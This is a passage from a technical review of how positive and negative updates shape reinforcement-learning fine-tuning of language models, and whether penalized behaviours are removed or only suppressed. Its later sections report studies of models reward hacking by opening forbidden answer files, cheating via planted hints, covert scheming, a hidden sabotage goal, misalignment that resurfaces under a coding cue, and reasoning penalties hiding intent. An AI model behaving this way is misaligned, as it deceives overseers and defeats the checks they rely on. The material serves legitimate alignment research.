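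The limits are relative, so they restrict rare tokens most in absolute terms. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. *DAPO* raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability to give rare tokens more room to grow. It kept the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let penalties push the probabilities of rare tokens toward zero. With this change, the AIME 2024 score rose from 36% to 38%.

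### Probing whole training runs

The effect of one update does not show where thousands of them lead, especially when positive updates accompany the negative ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, developed a method for studying whole runs, called endpoint probing. They let the fully trained model answer a set of held-out prompts and treat these answers as the endpoint of training. At each saved checkpoint they compute

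δ = ∇L_end · ∇L,

where L_end is the loss for predicting the final answers and L is the training loss. A positive δ means that a small gradient step on L would make the final answers more likely. Gradients add, so the method can score the positive and negative parts of the loss separately. In tests, δ closely matched the measured effect of one step.

In unlearning with NPO, which uses only penalties, δ was positive at every checkpoint. The penalties kept moving the model toward the answers it eventually gave, even though no example specified those answers. This effect weakened during training, so it might not last in longer runs.

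In DPO, the positive part drove the model toward its final answers on prompts like those in training. On a different set of prompts, the positive part drove it toward them early in training, and the negative part did later. In PPO and GRPO, the positive part consistently pointed toward the final answers, and the negative part pointed away from them. The two mostly canceled out. The small total that remained was usually slightly negative for PPO and varied in sign for GRPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that negative updates in these methods sustain exploration.

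The probe measures only alignment with the final answers, which need not be good, so a part with a negative score can still be useful. In DPO, removing the negative part early or the positive part late lowered the model's win rate, although each had a negative score at the time. The probe also uses the raw gradient of the clipped objective, leaving out the KL penalty and the optimizer's momentum and rescaling. These omitted factors may help explain how PPO reached its final answers even though its total score was slightly negative.

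The steady opposition in GRPO is puzzling because, with pass/fail rewards and exact on-policy sampling, s₊ and s₋ point in opposite directions on average, so reinforcing successes and penalizing failures should move the policy the same way. One possible cause is that some runs sampled at a reduced temperature or left out unlikely tokens, which makes the data more concentrated than the policy. Reinforcing any such sample then moves the policy toward its most likely responses, and penalizing any such sample moves it away from them. The final answers, chosen by taking the most likely token at each step, were mostly among these responses. These sampling settings cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO runs at the normal temperature of 1 showed the same pattern.

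Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the negative part during training and reported better scores for every model and task. The settings they selected give little support to any single account of what penalties do. One GRPO run strengthened the penalties, another weakened them by 10%, and a third periodically weakened them by at most 0.1%, which is too little to convincingly explain the improvement. The DPO experiments are stronger evidence for adjusting the two parts over time. With Qwen3-1.7B, several schedules that shifted weight from the positive part to the negative part raised the win rate from 72% to between 84% and 88%.

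## Training on successes only or on failures only

With pass/fail rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0 gives correct responses an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones 0, so the model learns only from its successes. With a baseline of 1, correct responses get 0 and incorrect ones get −1, so it learns only from its failures. The average on-policy update is the same for both methods, even though they have no training examples in common.

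If s₊ and s₋ now average ∇log π over all possible successes and failures, the average updates for a prompt with pass rate p are

baseline 0: p s₊
baseline 1: −(1 − p) s₋

Training on successes only follows the gradient of the probability of success, and training on failures only follows minus the gradient of the probability of failure. Those probabilities sum to one, so the two updates are equal. *Don't Let Gains FADE* lists nine methods that share this objective and differ only in their baselines.

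If models trained in these two ways turn out differently, the cause must be the finite number of samples, the step size, the repeated use of a batch, the optimizer, or some detail of the loss that breaks the equality.

### Equal averages from unequal samples

If a prompt has one correct and one wrong answer and the pass rate is 10%, successes-only training at a learning rate of 1 raises the correct answer's logit by 0.9 in one draw out of ten. Failures-only training raises it by 0.1 in nine draws out of ten. The average is 0.09 per draw either way, but the variance is 81 times larger with successes only. At a pass rate of 90%, failures-only training has the larger variance by the same factor.

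The methods also differ when both answers are correct or both are wrong. If A and B are both correct and equally likely, failures-only training leaves the policy unchanged. Successes-only training reinforces whichever answer the policy draws, so one draw of A raises the probability of drawing A again from 50% to 73%. Chung and colleagues saw this early commitment with low baselines. If A and B are both wrong, only failures-only training changes the policy. It lowers the drawn answer's probability from 50% to 27%, so the next draw will probably be the other answer.

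Going by these examples, training on successes only should narrow the policy and training on failures only should keep it spread out, even though both raise the pass rate by the same amount on average.

### Qwen2.5-Math trained on one sign

Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining. They trained it on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, with eight responses per prompt. The table gives the results in percent:

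| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Trained on failures only, the model came within a point of GRPO on MATH pass@1 and lost nothing at pass@256. Trained on successes only, it gained almost as much at pass@1 but scored below the untrained model from pass@4 onward. The MATH results are better evidence than those on AIME, which has only 30 problems. The pass@256 gap there between failures-only training and GRPO is a single problem.

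As predicted, entropy on the test problems dropped quickly when the model trained only on successes, stayed close to the untrained model's level when it trained only on failures, and fell gradually with PPO and GRPO.

The variant in the last row is also a change of baseline. Weighting successes by 0.1 and failures by −1 is the same as using a baseline of about 0.91 and a learning rate 10% higher, so its average update still follows the gradient of the pass rate.

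A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without long reasoning in a "thinking" mode. With thinking on, the model already scored 94.5% on MATH. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with thinking off. Failures-only training raised pass@1 to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, so both recovered an ability the model already had. Successes-only training did not improve the model and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. It reinforced the way the model already answered with thinking off, apparently before the better way had become common enough to be reinforced.

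### The loss they ran

The two average updates are equal only for a particular loss. The formulas of Zhu and colleagues contain an extra factor of π because they use a loss built from the token probabilities themselves. With that factor, the two averages would differ and there would be no puzzle. But the loss their appendix gives for the experiments uses PPO's clipped ratio with advantages of +1 or −1, which doesn't produce the extra factor at the first update on a batch.

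That loss still departs from the ideal because it divides by response length, which makes the average successes-only and failures-only updates differ by the gradient of the mean of 1/length. Compared with failures-only training, successes-only training therefore favors shorter responses, whether or not they are correct. The runs also split each batch of 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256, so most updates used responses from a slightly older policy. All the runs had a small entropy bonus, but only PPO and GRPO had a KL penalty. That penalty could explain some of GRPO's disadvantage at pass@256 or its advantage at pass@1.

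Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the puzzle more directly in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained models on science questions using GRPO with baselines of 0 and 1, and pass@1 was similar for both. Zhu and colleagues also found a small gap at pass@1, 1.6 points on MATH, so the surprising part of their result is the large gap at pass@256.

### Other models, less favorable results

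Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, using DAPO as the method with both signs:

| Model | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | improves, but less than with both | improves, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | guesses answers without reasoning | makes no steady progress, then produces garbled text |
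| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | gets worse | gets worse |

Only the first model, the one Zhu and colleagues had used, improved reliably when trained on successes only or failures only. Even on that model, failures-only training merely matched DAPO at pass@32. On the distilled model, which had learned long reasoning by imitating a stronger model, successes-only training shortened the responses. Failures-only training lengthened them and gave lower training rewards but better results on the validation problems.

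A successes-only method can reinforce guessing, as it did with Qwen3-8B-Base. The checker graded only the final answer, so a lucky guess received the same reward as a full solution. The training reward dropped sharply, and by the time it recovered, the model was giving answers with no working.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, reached a more positive conclusion about failures, partly on the same distilled model. They trained 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the last column averaging four tests unlike the training problems:

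| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 28.8 | 62.7 | 41.3 |
| | Both signs | 36.4 | 71.1 | 44.9 |
| | Failures only | 35.0 | 68.8 | 46.1 |
| | Successes only | 34.0 | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| 7B | None | 55.3 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
| | Both signs | 54.4 | 84.9 | 64.7 |
| | Failures only | 54.9 | 85.1 | 64.7 |
| | Successes only | 49.2 | 80.0 | 61.3 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on failures only worked as well as training on both successes and failures, while training on successes only lowered both competition scores. Mu and colleagues also added distracting text to the prompts, such as an insistent instruction to add 1 to the final answer. With these prompts, the smaller model averaged 45.4% after training on failures only, 42.4% after training on both and 39.7% after training on successes only. The ranking of failures-only and successes-only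 training on the smaller model hardly changed when they removed GRPO's division by response length.

Failures-only training damaged a model in Tang and colleagues' experiments but helped the same model in Mu and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the two groups weighted the failures differently. Mu and colleagues calculated GRPO's advantages from all the responses and then discarded those of one sign. For a prompt with pass rate p, in a large group and before division by the standard deviation, successes contribute (1 − p) times the gradient of the pass rate and failures contribute p times it. Successes therefore supply nine tenths of the average update at a pass rate of 10%, and one tenth at 90%. Discarding them shifts training toward prompts the model usually solves, and groups with no correct answer have no effect. Tang and colleagues' written objective instead gives every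 failure the same weight, so prompts the model can't solve produce the most penalties.

Tang and colleagues also made about 16 updates from each batch and used no KL penalty, while Mu and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the best validation score, which can hide a later decline. No experiment has separated these causes. Zhu and colleagues themselves report a noticeable decline after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone, but not when they kept the successes at a weight of 0.1.

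### Rejection sampling

Imitating one's own correct answers is an older method than GRPO, usually known as rejection sampling. The model writes several responses, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. This is the baseline-0 update, and it can be hard to beat. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared it with GRPO on two models, using four responses per prompt. Their version, RAFT++, adds PPO's clipped ratio. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks:

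| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Successes only (RAFT++) | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. After that, its entropy was low, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' entropy curves, but Xiong and colleagues measured only average accuracy, which losing variety does little to harm.

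Plain REINFORCE with rewards of ±1 (third row), which uses every failure at full weight, scored below RAFT++ on both models, with a larger gap on the weaker one. Most of the damage seemed to come from prompts where all four responses were wrong, since removing these gave the largest improvement in training reward. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main benefit is that it ignores such prompts. But their variant that subtracts the group mean also gives all-wrong prompts a weight of zero, and it did not improve the reward, which complicates this explanation.

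*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that in TinyZero, a small setup for training reasoning from scratch, training on successes only did significantly worse than training with the update direction that RLOO and GRPO use.

When the data come from an older policy, the two signs no longer have the same average update, so the balance between them affects the policy that training produces. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) trained on fixed sets of 50,000 responses to grade-school problems, either 10% or 50% of them correct, and moved the baseline to change the share of the total weight that fell on the correct ones. Accuracy suffered when that share was very small, and it fell markedly once the share rose above 50%. A share of 50% corresponds to a baseline equal to the average reward, so a higher share requires a lower baseline, which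 is what Arnal and colleagues recommended for off-policy data. The conclusions probably differ because only the tapered method shrinks the penalty on a response as the current policy becomes less likely to produce it, which removes much of the danger that a low baseline guards against.

### Which failures are worth penalizing

A failure can be an arithmetic slip in a sound argument or a page of nonsense. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write well-structured solutions with wrong answers, then used these as the rejected responses in DPO. The preferred responses were the target model's own correct ones, so this tests the quality of failures and not failures alone. All three target models had already gone through reinforcement learning. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks, recalculated here because the printed averages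 divide seven scores by eight:

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary failures | Plausible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 27.4% | 28.3% |

Training on ordinary failures made all three models worse, while training on plausible ones made them slightly better. The improvements are small enough to be noise, so the harm is the firmer finding. Even that fits poorly with Deng and colleagues' result that penalizing nearly correct answers does the most to hold back correct ones. Penalizing a plausible failure may provide more information about what went wrong but also do more damage to the sound steps around the error. Which effect is larger probably depends on how strongly training reinforces correct responses at the same time.

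### Commitment and the optimizer

Early commitment explains much of the difference between training on successes and training on failures, including the fast start of successes-only training, its fall in entropy, its plateau and its loss at high k. Xiong and colleagues also tested this explanation by giving RAFT++, which trains only on successes, the higher upper clip limit from *DAPO*. Entropy fell less and later results improved. Part of the benefit of training on failures is therefore that it slows the narrowing of the policy, which other changes can also do.

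The optimizer may explain why failures-only training produced garbled text, which commitment does not explain. Language-model training normally uses Adam or a close relative, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. *Don't Let Gains FADE* works out the effect on tokens the model never samples. Each success lowers such a token's logit in proportion to its probability, and each failure raises it. Sampling the token itself would cancel these changes on average, but a token with a probability of one in a million is sampled only about once in a million draws.

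The uncanceled remainder is negligible with plain gradient descent, but Adam magnifies it, so every unsampled token moves by about the same amount. The direction depends only on the sign of the summed advantages, so successes-only training pushes down the whole tail of unlikely tokens and failures-only training raises it, including tokens that make no sense in context. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so the pushes largely cancel.

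The program that generates the responses and the one that computes the gradients also assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Tang and colleagues found that training on failures widened this difference, and that giving failures more weight widened it further. The data then become increasingly off-policy, which weakens the guarantee that the two signs agree on average.

High entropy is not valuable in itself. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, runs with higher entropy had less varied output. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama models kept more varied responses than Qwen models throughout training and still generalized worse. The Llama models often gave correct answers after reasoning that did not support them.

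### The base model and the trouble with Qwen

Much of the favorable evidence for one-sign training comes from Qwen2.5-Math models, which have also gained accuracy from random and even incorrect rewards. A model should learn nothing from random rewards. If a coin toss decides each reward, the average on-policy update is exactly zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes three competing explanations for the gains: clipping, contamination (the possibility that test problems were in the model's pretraining data) and the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also discusses contamination, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy.

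The effect seen in Qwen also appears in OLMo-2, an open language model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained successive OLMo-2 checkpoints with either true or random rewards. Early checkpoints barely improved with either. Later ones improved with true rewards, and some runs that started from mid-training checkpoints, which come from a late phase of pretraining, also reached high accuracy with random rewards. Updates that carry no information about correctness can apparently help a model that already has the skill but uses it inconsistently.

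This makes it less clear how much of the gain reported by Zhu and colleagues came from learning from failures. Failures-only training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 63.2% to 75.7% on MATH, but almost any training that kept the model stable might have produced some of that gain. They did not include a run with random rewards to measure how much. The starting score also depends heavily on the setup. The same untrained model scored 41.3% on a subset of the same test problems when Xiong and colleagues used a different prompt and a higher sampling temperature. These problems affect the comparison between successes-only and failures-only training less, because both runs started from the same model and were evaluated on the same tests.

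Rahman and colleagues provide evidence that pretraining matters more than the model family. Llama models trained on only eight problems reached nearly full training reward within about 60 steps, but improved little on other problems. After further pretraining on mathematics and supervised training on explicit reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generalized in settings where it had failed before.

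### What each sign is good for

Training on successes works best for making a rare good response common, while training on failures works best for removing frequent errors without ruling out the alternatives. Most models seem to need both, with somewhat more weight on failures than GRPO gives them. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of one sign by factors from 0.2 to 5, and validation accuracy was highest when failures had twice the relative weight of successes. *Don't Let Gains FADE* settled on failure weights of two to just over three times the balanced level for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 1.25 times for a 32-billion-parameter one. It recommends starting from equal weights and adding a bias toward failures only if entropy collapses.

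The order in which training uses successes and failures can matter too. In a three-stage run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Mu and colleagues used only failures in the first two stages and both successes and failures in the last. The model averaged 49.6% over ten tests, compared with 49.0% when trained on only failures throughout and 47.5% when trained on both throughout.

Training on failures alone cannot teach a model a response that it almost never produces. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of one in a million and 999 wrong answers share the rest equally. Eliminating one wrong answer raises the correct one only to about 1.001 in a million, because nearly all the freed probability goes to the other wrong answers. If the model does produce the correct answer, failures-only training ignores it, whereas a single successes-only update at a learning rate of 1 would multiply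 its probability by about 2.7. But with eight responses per prompt, the model will hardly ever produce the correct answer, and when it doesn't, neither method can do much to raise that answer's probability.

*Zero Collapse* (2026) describes the same limit in tasks where the reward drops abruptly to zero beyond a threshold. A positive baseline lets zero-reward samples contribute to the update, which made learning more stable near the threshold. But once the policy had stopped sampling informative actions, the baseline did not systematically steer it back to them.

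Adding correct solutions from another model does not always help. Mu and colleagues took problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at most once in eight attempts and replaced some of its wrong responses with correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was no better than with continued training on the same problems without the added solutions.

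## Whether a penalized behavior is removed or only held back

Penalties can make a behavior rare without destroying the model's ability to produce it. Suppose a coding model used to pass its tests by reading a hidden answer file, but almost never reads the file after training. The behavior is removed if the weights no longer carry out the computation behind it. It is gated if the computation still works but another part of the network keeps it from affecting the output. It is outcompeted if the computation still affects the output but some other behavior now gets a higher score. Later training, an unfamiliar prompt or a small edit to the weights can more easily bring back a gated or outcompeted behavior than a removed one.

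Researchers have several ways to tell these outcomes apart:

| Test | Removed | Gated | Outcompeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the computation inside the model | absent | present | present |
| Switch off whatever blocks the behavior | no return | returns | no effect |
| Switch off the preferred alternative | no return | no return | returns |
| Retrain on examples of the behavior | as slow as in a model that never had it | fast | fast |
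| Try unfamiliar contexts | no return | returns where the gate fails to act | returns where the alternative is weak |

In practice, the results of these tests are harder to interpret. Researchers usually examine the model's internal activations with a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from them. A probe that detects cheating may show only that the model recognizes cheating, which it also has to do to avoid it. Relearning speed is weak evidence without a comparison model that never had the behavior.

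### The fading penalty

On-policy training penalizes a behavior only when the model samples it, so the pressure fades as the behavior becomes rare. Take a bad action worth 0 and a good one worth 1, and let p be the probability of the bad one. The value is 1 − p, so the bad action's advantage is −(1 − p), and the average change to its logit is

−p(1 − p).

This push is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001, a 250-fold drop. At a learning rate of 0.1, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 540 average updates, and reaching 0.001 takes about 4,500 more. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, helps only a little. With groups of eight, the push still falls about 176-fold, because at p = 0.001 more than 99% of groups contain no bad action and produce no update.

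Imitating good responses has the same weakness. Raising the log-probability of the good action lowers the bad action's logit in proportion to its probability p, so the effect vanishes as p falls. Imitation makes this small change at every step, whereas a penalty makes a large change only when the bad action is sampled, which is rare.

The fading also slows any return of the behavior. If the rewards are swapped so that the bad action is worth 1, the average push toward it is again p(1 − p), and a policy that rarely tries the action rarely sees the new reward. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes this in simulated agents trained with distorted rewards. Some of the resulting problems disappeared when the distortion ended, but learned avoidance persisted because the agents never encountered the evidence that would have corrected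 it. A behavior that does not reappear during further reinforcement learning may therefore still be intact. Relearning tests usually train on written examples instead, so the model does not have to sample the behavior itself.

### A gate and a generator

A network with three adjustable numbers shows where the pressure goes while it lasts. Let h be the strength of the generator, the part that computes the bad behavior. A gate g multiplies the generator's output, and c is the strength of the good alternative. The log-odds of the bad behavior are

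z = g h − c.

One average update with learning rate η changes the three numbers by

change in h = −η p(1 − p) g
change in g = −η p(1 − p) h
change in c = +η p(1 − p).

The generator's update is proportional to the gate, and the gate's update is proportional to the generator. Suppose the generator is h = 8, the gate is g = 1 and the alternative is c = 4, so the bad behavior has a probability of 98%. The first small update lowers z in proportion to h² + g² + 1 = 66. The change in the gate accounts for 64 of those 66 parts, and the changes in the generator and the alternative account for one each.

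With small steps, the gate reaches zero when the generator has fallen only from 8 to 7.94 and the alternative has risen from 4 to 4.13. At that point the bad behavior has a probability of 1.6%, and resetting the gate to 1 would bring it back to 98%. A gate of zero makes the generator's update zero, so the penalty no longer weakens the generator. If training continues, the gate turns negative and the updates strengthen the generator slightly, because a stronger generator then suppresses the behavior more.

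The same numbers show what a relearning test can detect. Consider three networks that all produce the bad behavior 1.6% of the time, and train each on examples of it:

| Network | h | g | c | Initial relearning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0 | 1 | 4.13 | 2 |
| Gated | 7.94 | 0 | 4.13 | 64 |
| Outcompeted | 8 | 1 | 12.13 | 66 |

Fast relearning distinguishes a removed behavior from the other two, but it cannot distinguish a gated behavior from an outcompeted one.

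The result depends on the starting values. With h = 1 and g = 8, the same training would reduce the generator to zero and leave the gate almost unchanged. A reason to expect gating in language models is that the computation behind a bad behavior often also has good uses. Moderating a forum requires knowledge of insults, and honest work requires opening files. Rewards for those uses increase the generator again whenever a penalty weakens it.

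### Looking inside trained models

The best-known internal evidence for gating comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, before and after DPO training against toxic text. Each neuron in the model's MLP layers has a key vector, which determines when the neuron is active, and a value vector, which the active neuron adds to the model's internal representation of the text. Lee, Bai and colleagues used a toxicity probe to find value vectors that promoted swear words and insults.

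Lee and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations, and its toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The training barely changed the toxic value vectors. Instead, many small changes in earlier layers shifted the internal representation so that it activated the neurons associated with those vectors less. When the researchers multiplied seven of the key vectors by ten, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

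Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, that these neurons were only a small part of the explanation. In four models that had not been trained with DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, with roughly half of them pushing toward toxicity and half away from it.

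The two findings are compatible because the toxic neurons could still produce toxic text, even though turning them down was not the main way DPO reduced it. But a tenfold increase is drastic and might also make a model without DPO training more toxic. The return to almost exactly the original score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that DPO was blocking toxic text through a single mechanism.

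Reinforcement learning also leaves most weights almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes the difference mainly to training on data close to what the model already produces.

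A particular behavior may be lost even if most weights are unchanged. The changes were spread over nearly every weight matrix, and altering even 5% of the weights could disable a computation that depends on them. Mukherjee and colleagues also found this pattern after rejection sampling, which trains only on successes, so penalties are not needed to produce it.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with Dr. GRPO. To find each model's circuit, the set of components that carries out a task, they replaced the activity of attention heads with activity from altered questions and learned which replacements changed the answer. The original model's circuit had 297 heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning contained 52% of them, and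 the circuit after reinforcement learning contained 68%.

Each circuit includes about half of the model's heads, so even two unrelated circuits would overlap a lot. The overlap expected by chance is 46% for the supervised model and 51% for the model trained further with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning model's circuit still exceeds chance by more than the supervised model's, which overlaps with the original hardly more than a random circuit would. The circuits also served a skill that training rewarded, so they do not show what happens to a penalized skill.

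None of these four studies isolates negative updates, because DPO trains on preferred and rejected responses together and the reinforcement-learning runs used advantages of both signs. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) separates the gradient by sign. The part from negative advantages was closer to the direction of the whole update, at an average angle of 28.0° compared with 40.5° for the positive part. This suggests that penalties contribute substantially to the direction of training, but it doesn't show whether the computation they act on survives.

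### Conduct outside the training task

Penalties against cheating can carry over to tasks that were not in training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, gave Qwen3.5-9B an arithmetic game in which it had to reach a target number. In the prompt, they gave an interval containing the target and told the model not to open a file that held the exact number. With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

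They then lowered the reward of attempts whose internal activations most resembled those of a forbidden file access. Peeking almost disappeared within about ten updates, and the model eventually solved 96–98% of the problems without it. In a chess task not used in training, the untrained model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of attempts. The model trained with ordinary GRPO did so in 99%, and the penalized models in at most 0.4%.

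The chess result is hard to explain by competition alone. In the arithmetic game, the model had an alternative that earned just as much reward, because the target was always the lowest number in the interval. Chess had no such shortcut, and the penalized models solved only 48–71% of the puzzles honestly. Peeking did not return, even though it would have helped with the rest. The penalty seems to have created a general reluctance to open forbidden files, or strengthened one the model already had.

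Fel and colleagues also tried discarding the attempts in which the model peeked, so that these received neither reward nor penalty. This prevented cheating in only one of three runs. Of the experiments described here, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of penalties, and it suggests that withholding reward from cheating is often not enough to prevent it.

A probe newly trained on the penalized models' activations still distinguished forbidden file accesses from permitted ones with 97–98% accuracy. Because the original model wrote the transcripts used in this test, the result shows that the penalized models' activations still encoded the distinction, but not that these models were inclined to make forbidden accesses. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when training could directly alter the activations it used, and to 87–90% when it could not. A drop in an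 old probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a behavior is gone.

Training against deception has also generalized broadly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to cite and apply written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. The training covered a narrow set of situations, but in tests on 26 different ones, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Further training of o4-mini on other abilities raised its rate only to 0.8%.

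Part of that drop may have come from the models recognizing the tests. The share of o4-mini's responses that mentioned being evaluated rose from 0.9% to 5.5%, and in experiments with o3, reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions. Apollo Research also reports an experiment in which o4-mini first learned a hidden goal of sabotaging a successor model. The anti-scheming training mostly suppressed that goal, but determined testers could still find cases where the model acted on it. The training taught rules as well as discouraging violations, so these results do not show what penalties would do alone.

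Suppressed behavior can also return when a prompt resembles the original training data, much as extinguished responses in animals can return in another setting. Earlier work had found that a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. The harmful answers almost disappeared on the standard test questions. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, harmful answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of the total.

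Mixing the two kinds of data in one training run made harmful answers depend much more on context. With 20% insecure code, the model gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. It had apparently learned to give them mainly in a coding context, which is a form of gating. Because all this training was supervised, the results show that fine-tuning can hide a behavior behind a cue, but they don't show that penalties do the same.

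Penalizing a model's visible reasoning, a possibility that *CoT Monitoring* examines, can hide its intent without ending the conduct.

### How quickly cheating returns

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct relearning tests in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had chosen option E. The model cheats if it answers correctly without the hint but switches to the planted wrong answer with it. The original model did this on 26.1% of the questions it could answer, and the trained one on 70.3%.

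They then suppressed the cheating in several ways. GRPO used four responses per question, with a reward of +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one. Finally, they trained each model further, either on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or on 2,000 examples of cheating. PEARL is their own variant of GRPO. The table gives the cheating rates:

| Suppression method | After suppression | After unrelated training | After retraining on cheating |
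|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The penalized model seems to have relearned cheating only slightly faster than the original model learned it. About 2,000 examples were enough to teach the original model to cheat, and that training multiplied its odds of cheating by 6.7. Retraining after GRPO brought back half of the original cheating rate, multiplying the odds by 8.1. This comparison is rough because the result also depends on the training settings. Based on the gate-and-generator example, the difference should have been much larger if the whole cheating mechanism had survived intact.

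The increase after unrelated training is harder to attribute to new learning, because that training included no examples of cheating. It may be a partial return to the original model's behavior, since that model followed the hint about a quarter of the time.

GRPO did not reduce cheating in the smaller Qwen3-4B. The cheating rate was 71.9% before GRPO and 74.8% after it, and accuracy on questions without hints fell to 25.1%. Training on the unrelated reasoning examples then reduced cheating to 5.2% and raised accuracy to 50.8%. These examples did not penalize cheating, so better reasoning probably replaced it.

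Relearning was much slower for a broader kind of misconduct. He et al. trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions were harmful. They then reduced the rate to 3.15% using general safety data, with a short round of supervised training followed by GRPO. Retraining on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised the rate to only 6.28%, compared with 14.82% for a model that had received supervised safety training alone.

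This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than hold back a behavior in a way that is easily reversed. However, the model was retrained on insecure code, not on harmful answers. Suppression may have broken the link between the two while leaving the model able to give harmful answers. Retraining on a few harmful answers would test that directly.

### Attempts at deeper removal

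Methods designed to erase a behavior can also fail, either by leaving much of it in place or by destroying other abilities. He and colleagues also applied gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, to recorded cheating responses, while training normally on questions without hints. This applies the penalty only to the cheating examples and keeps it from fading as it does in on-policy training. GPT-OSS-20B still cheated 44.7% of the time afterward. Qwen3-4B cheated only 0.6% of the time, but it also correctly answered just 0.7% of the questions with hints. The method had reduced cheating by destroying the model's ability to answer such questions.

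PEARL works against the fading penalty more selectively, by starting some responses partway through a misdeed:

1. Before suppression begins, the cheating model writes responses, and the algorithm saves those that cheat.
2. During training, the algorithm cuts a saved response at a random point and gives the first part to the current model.
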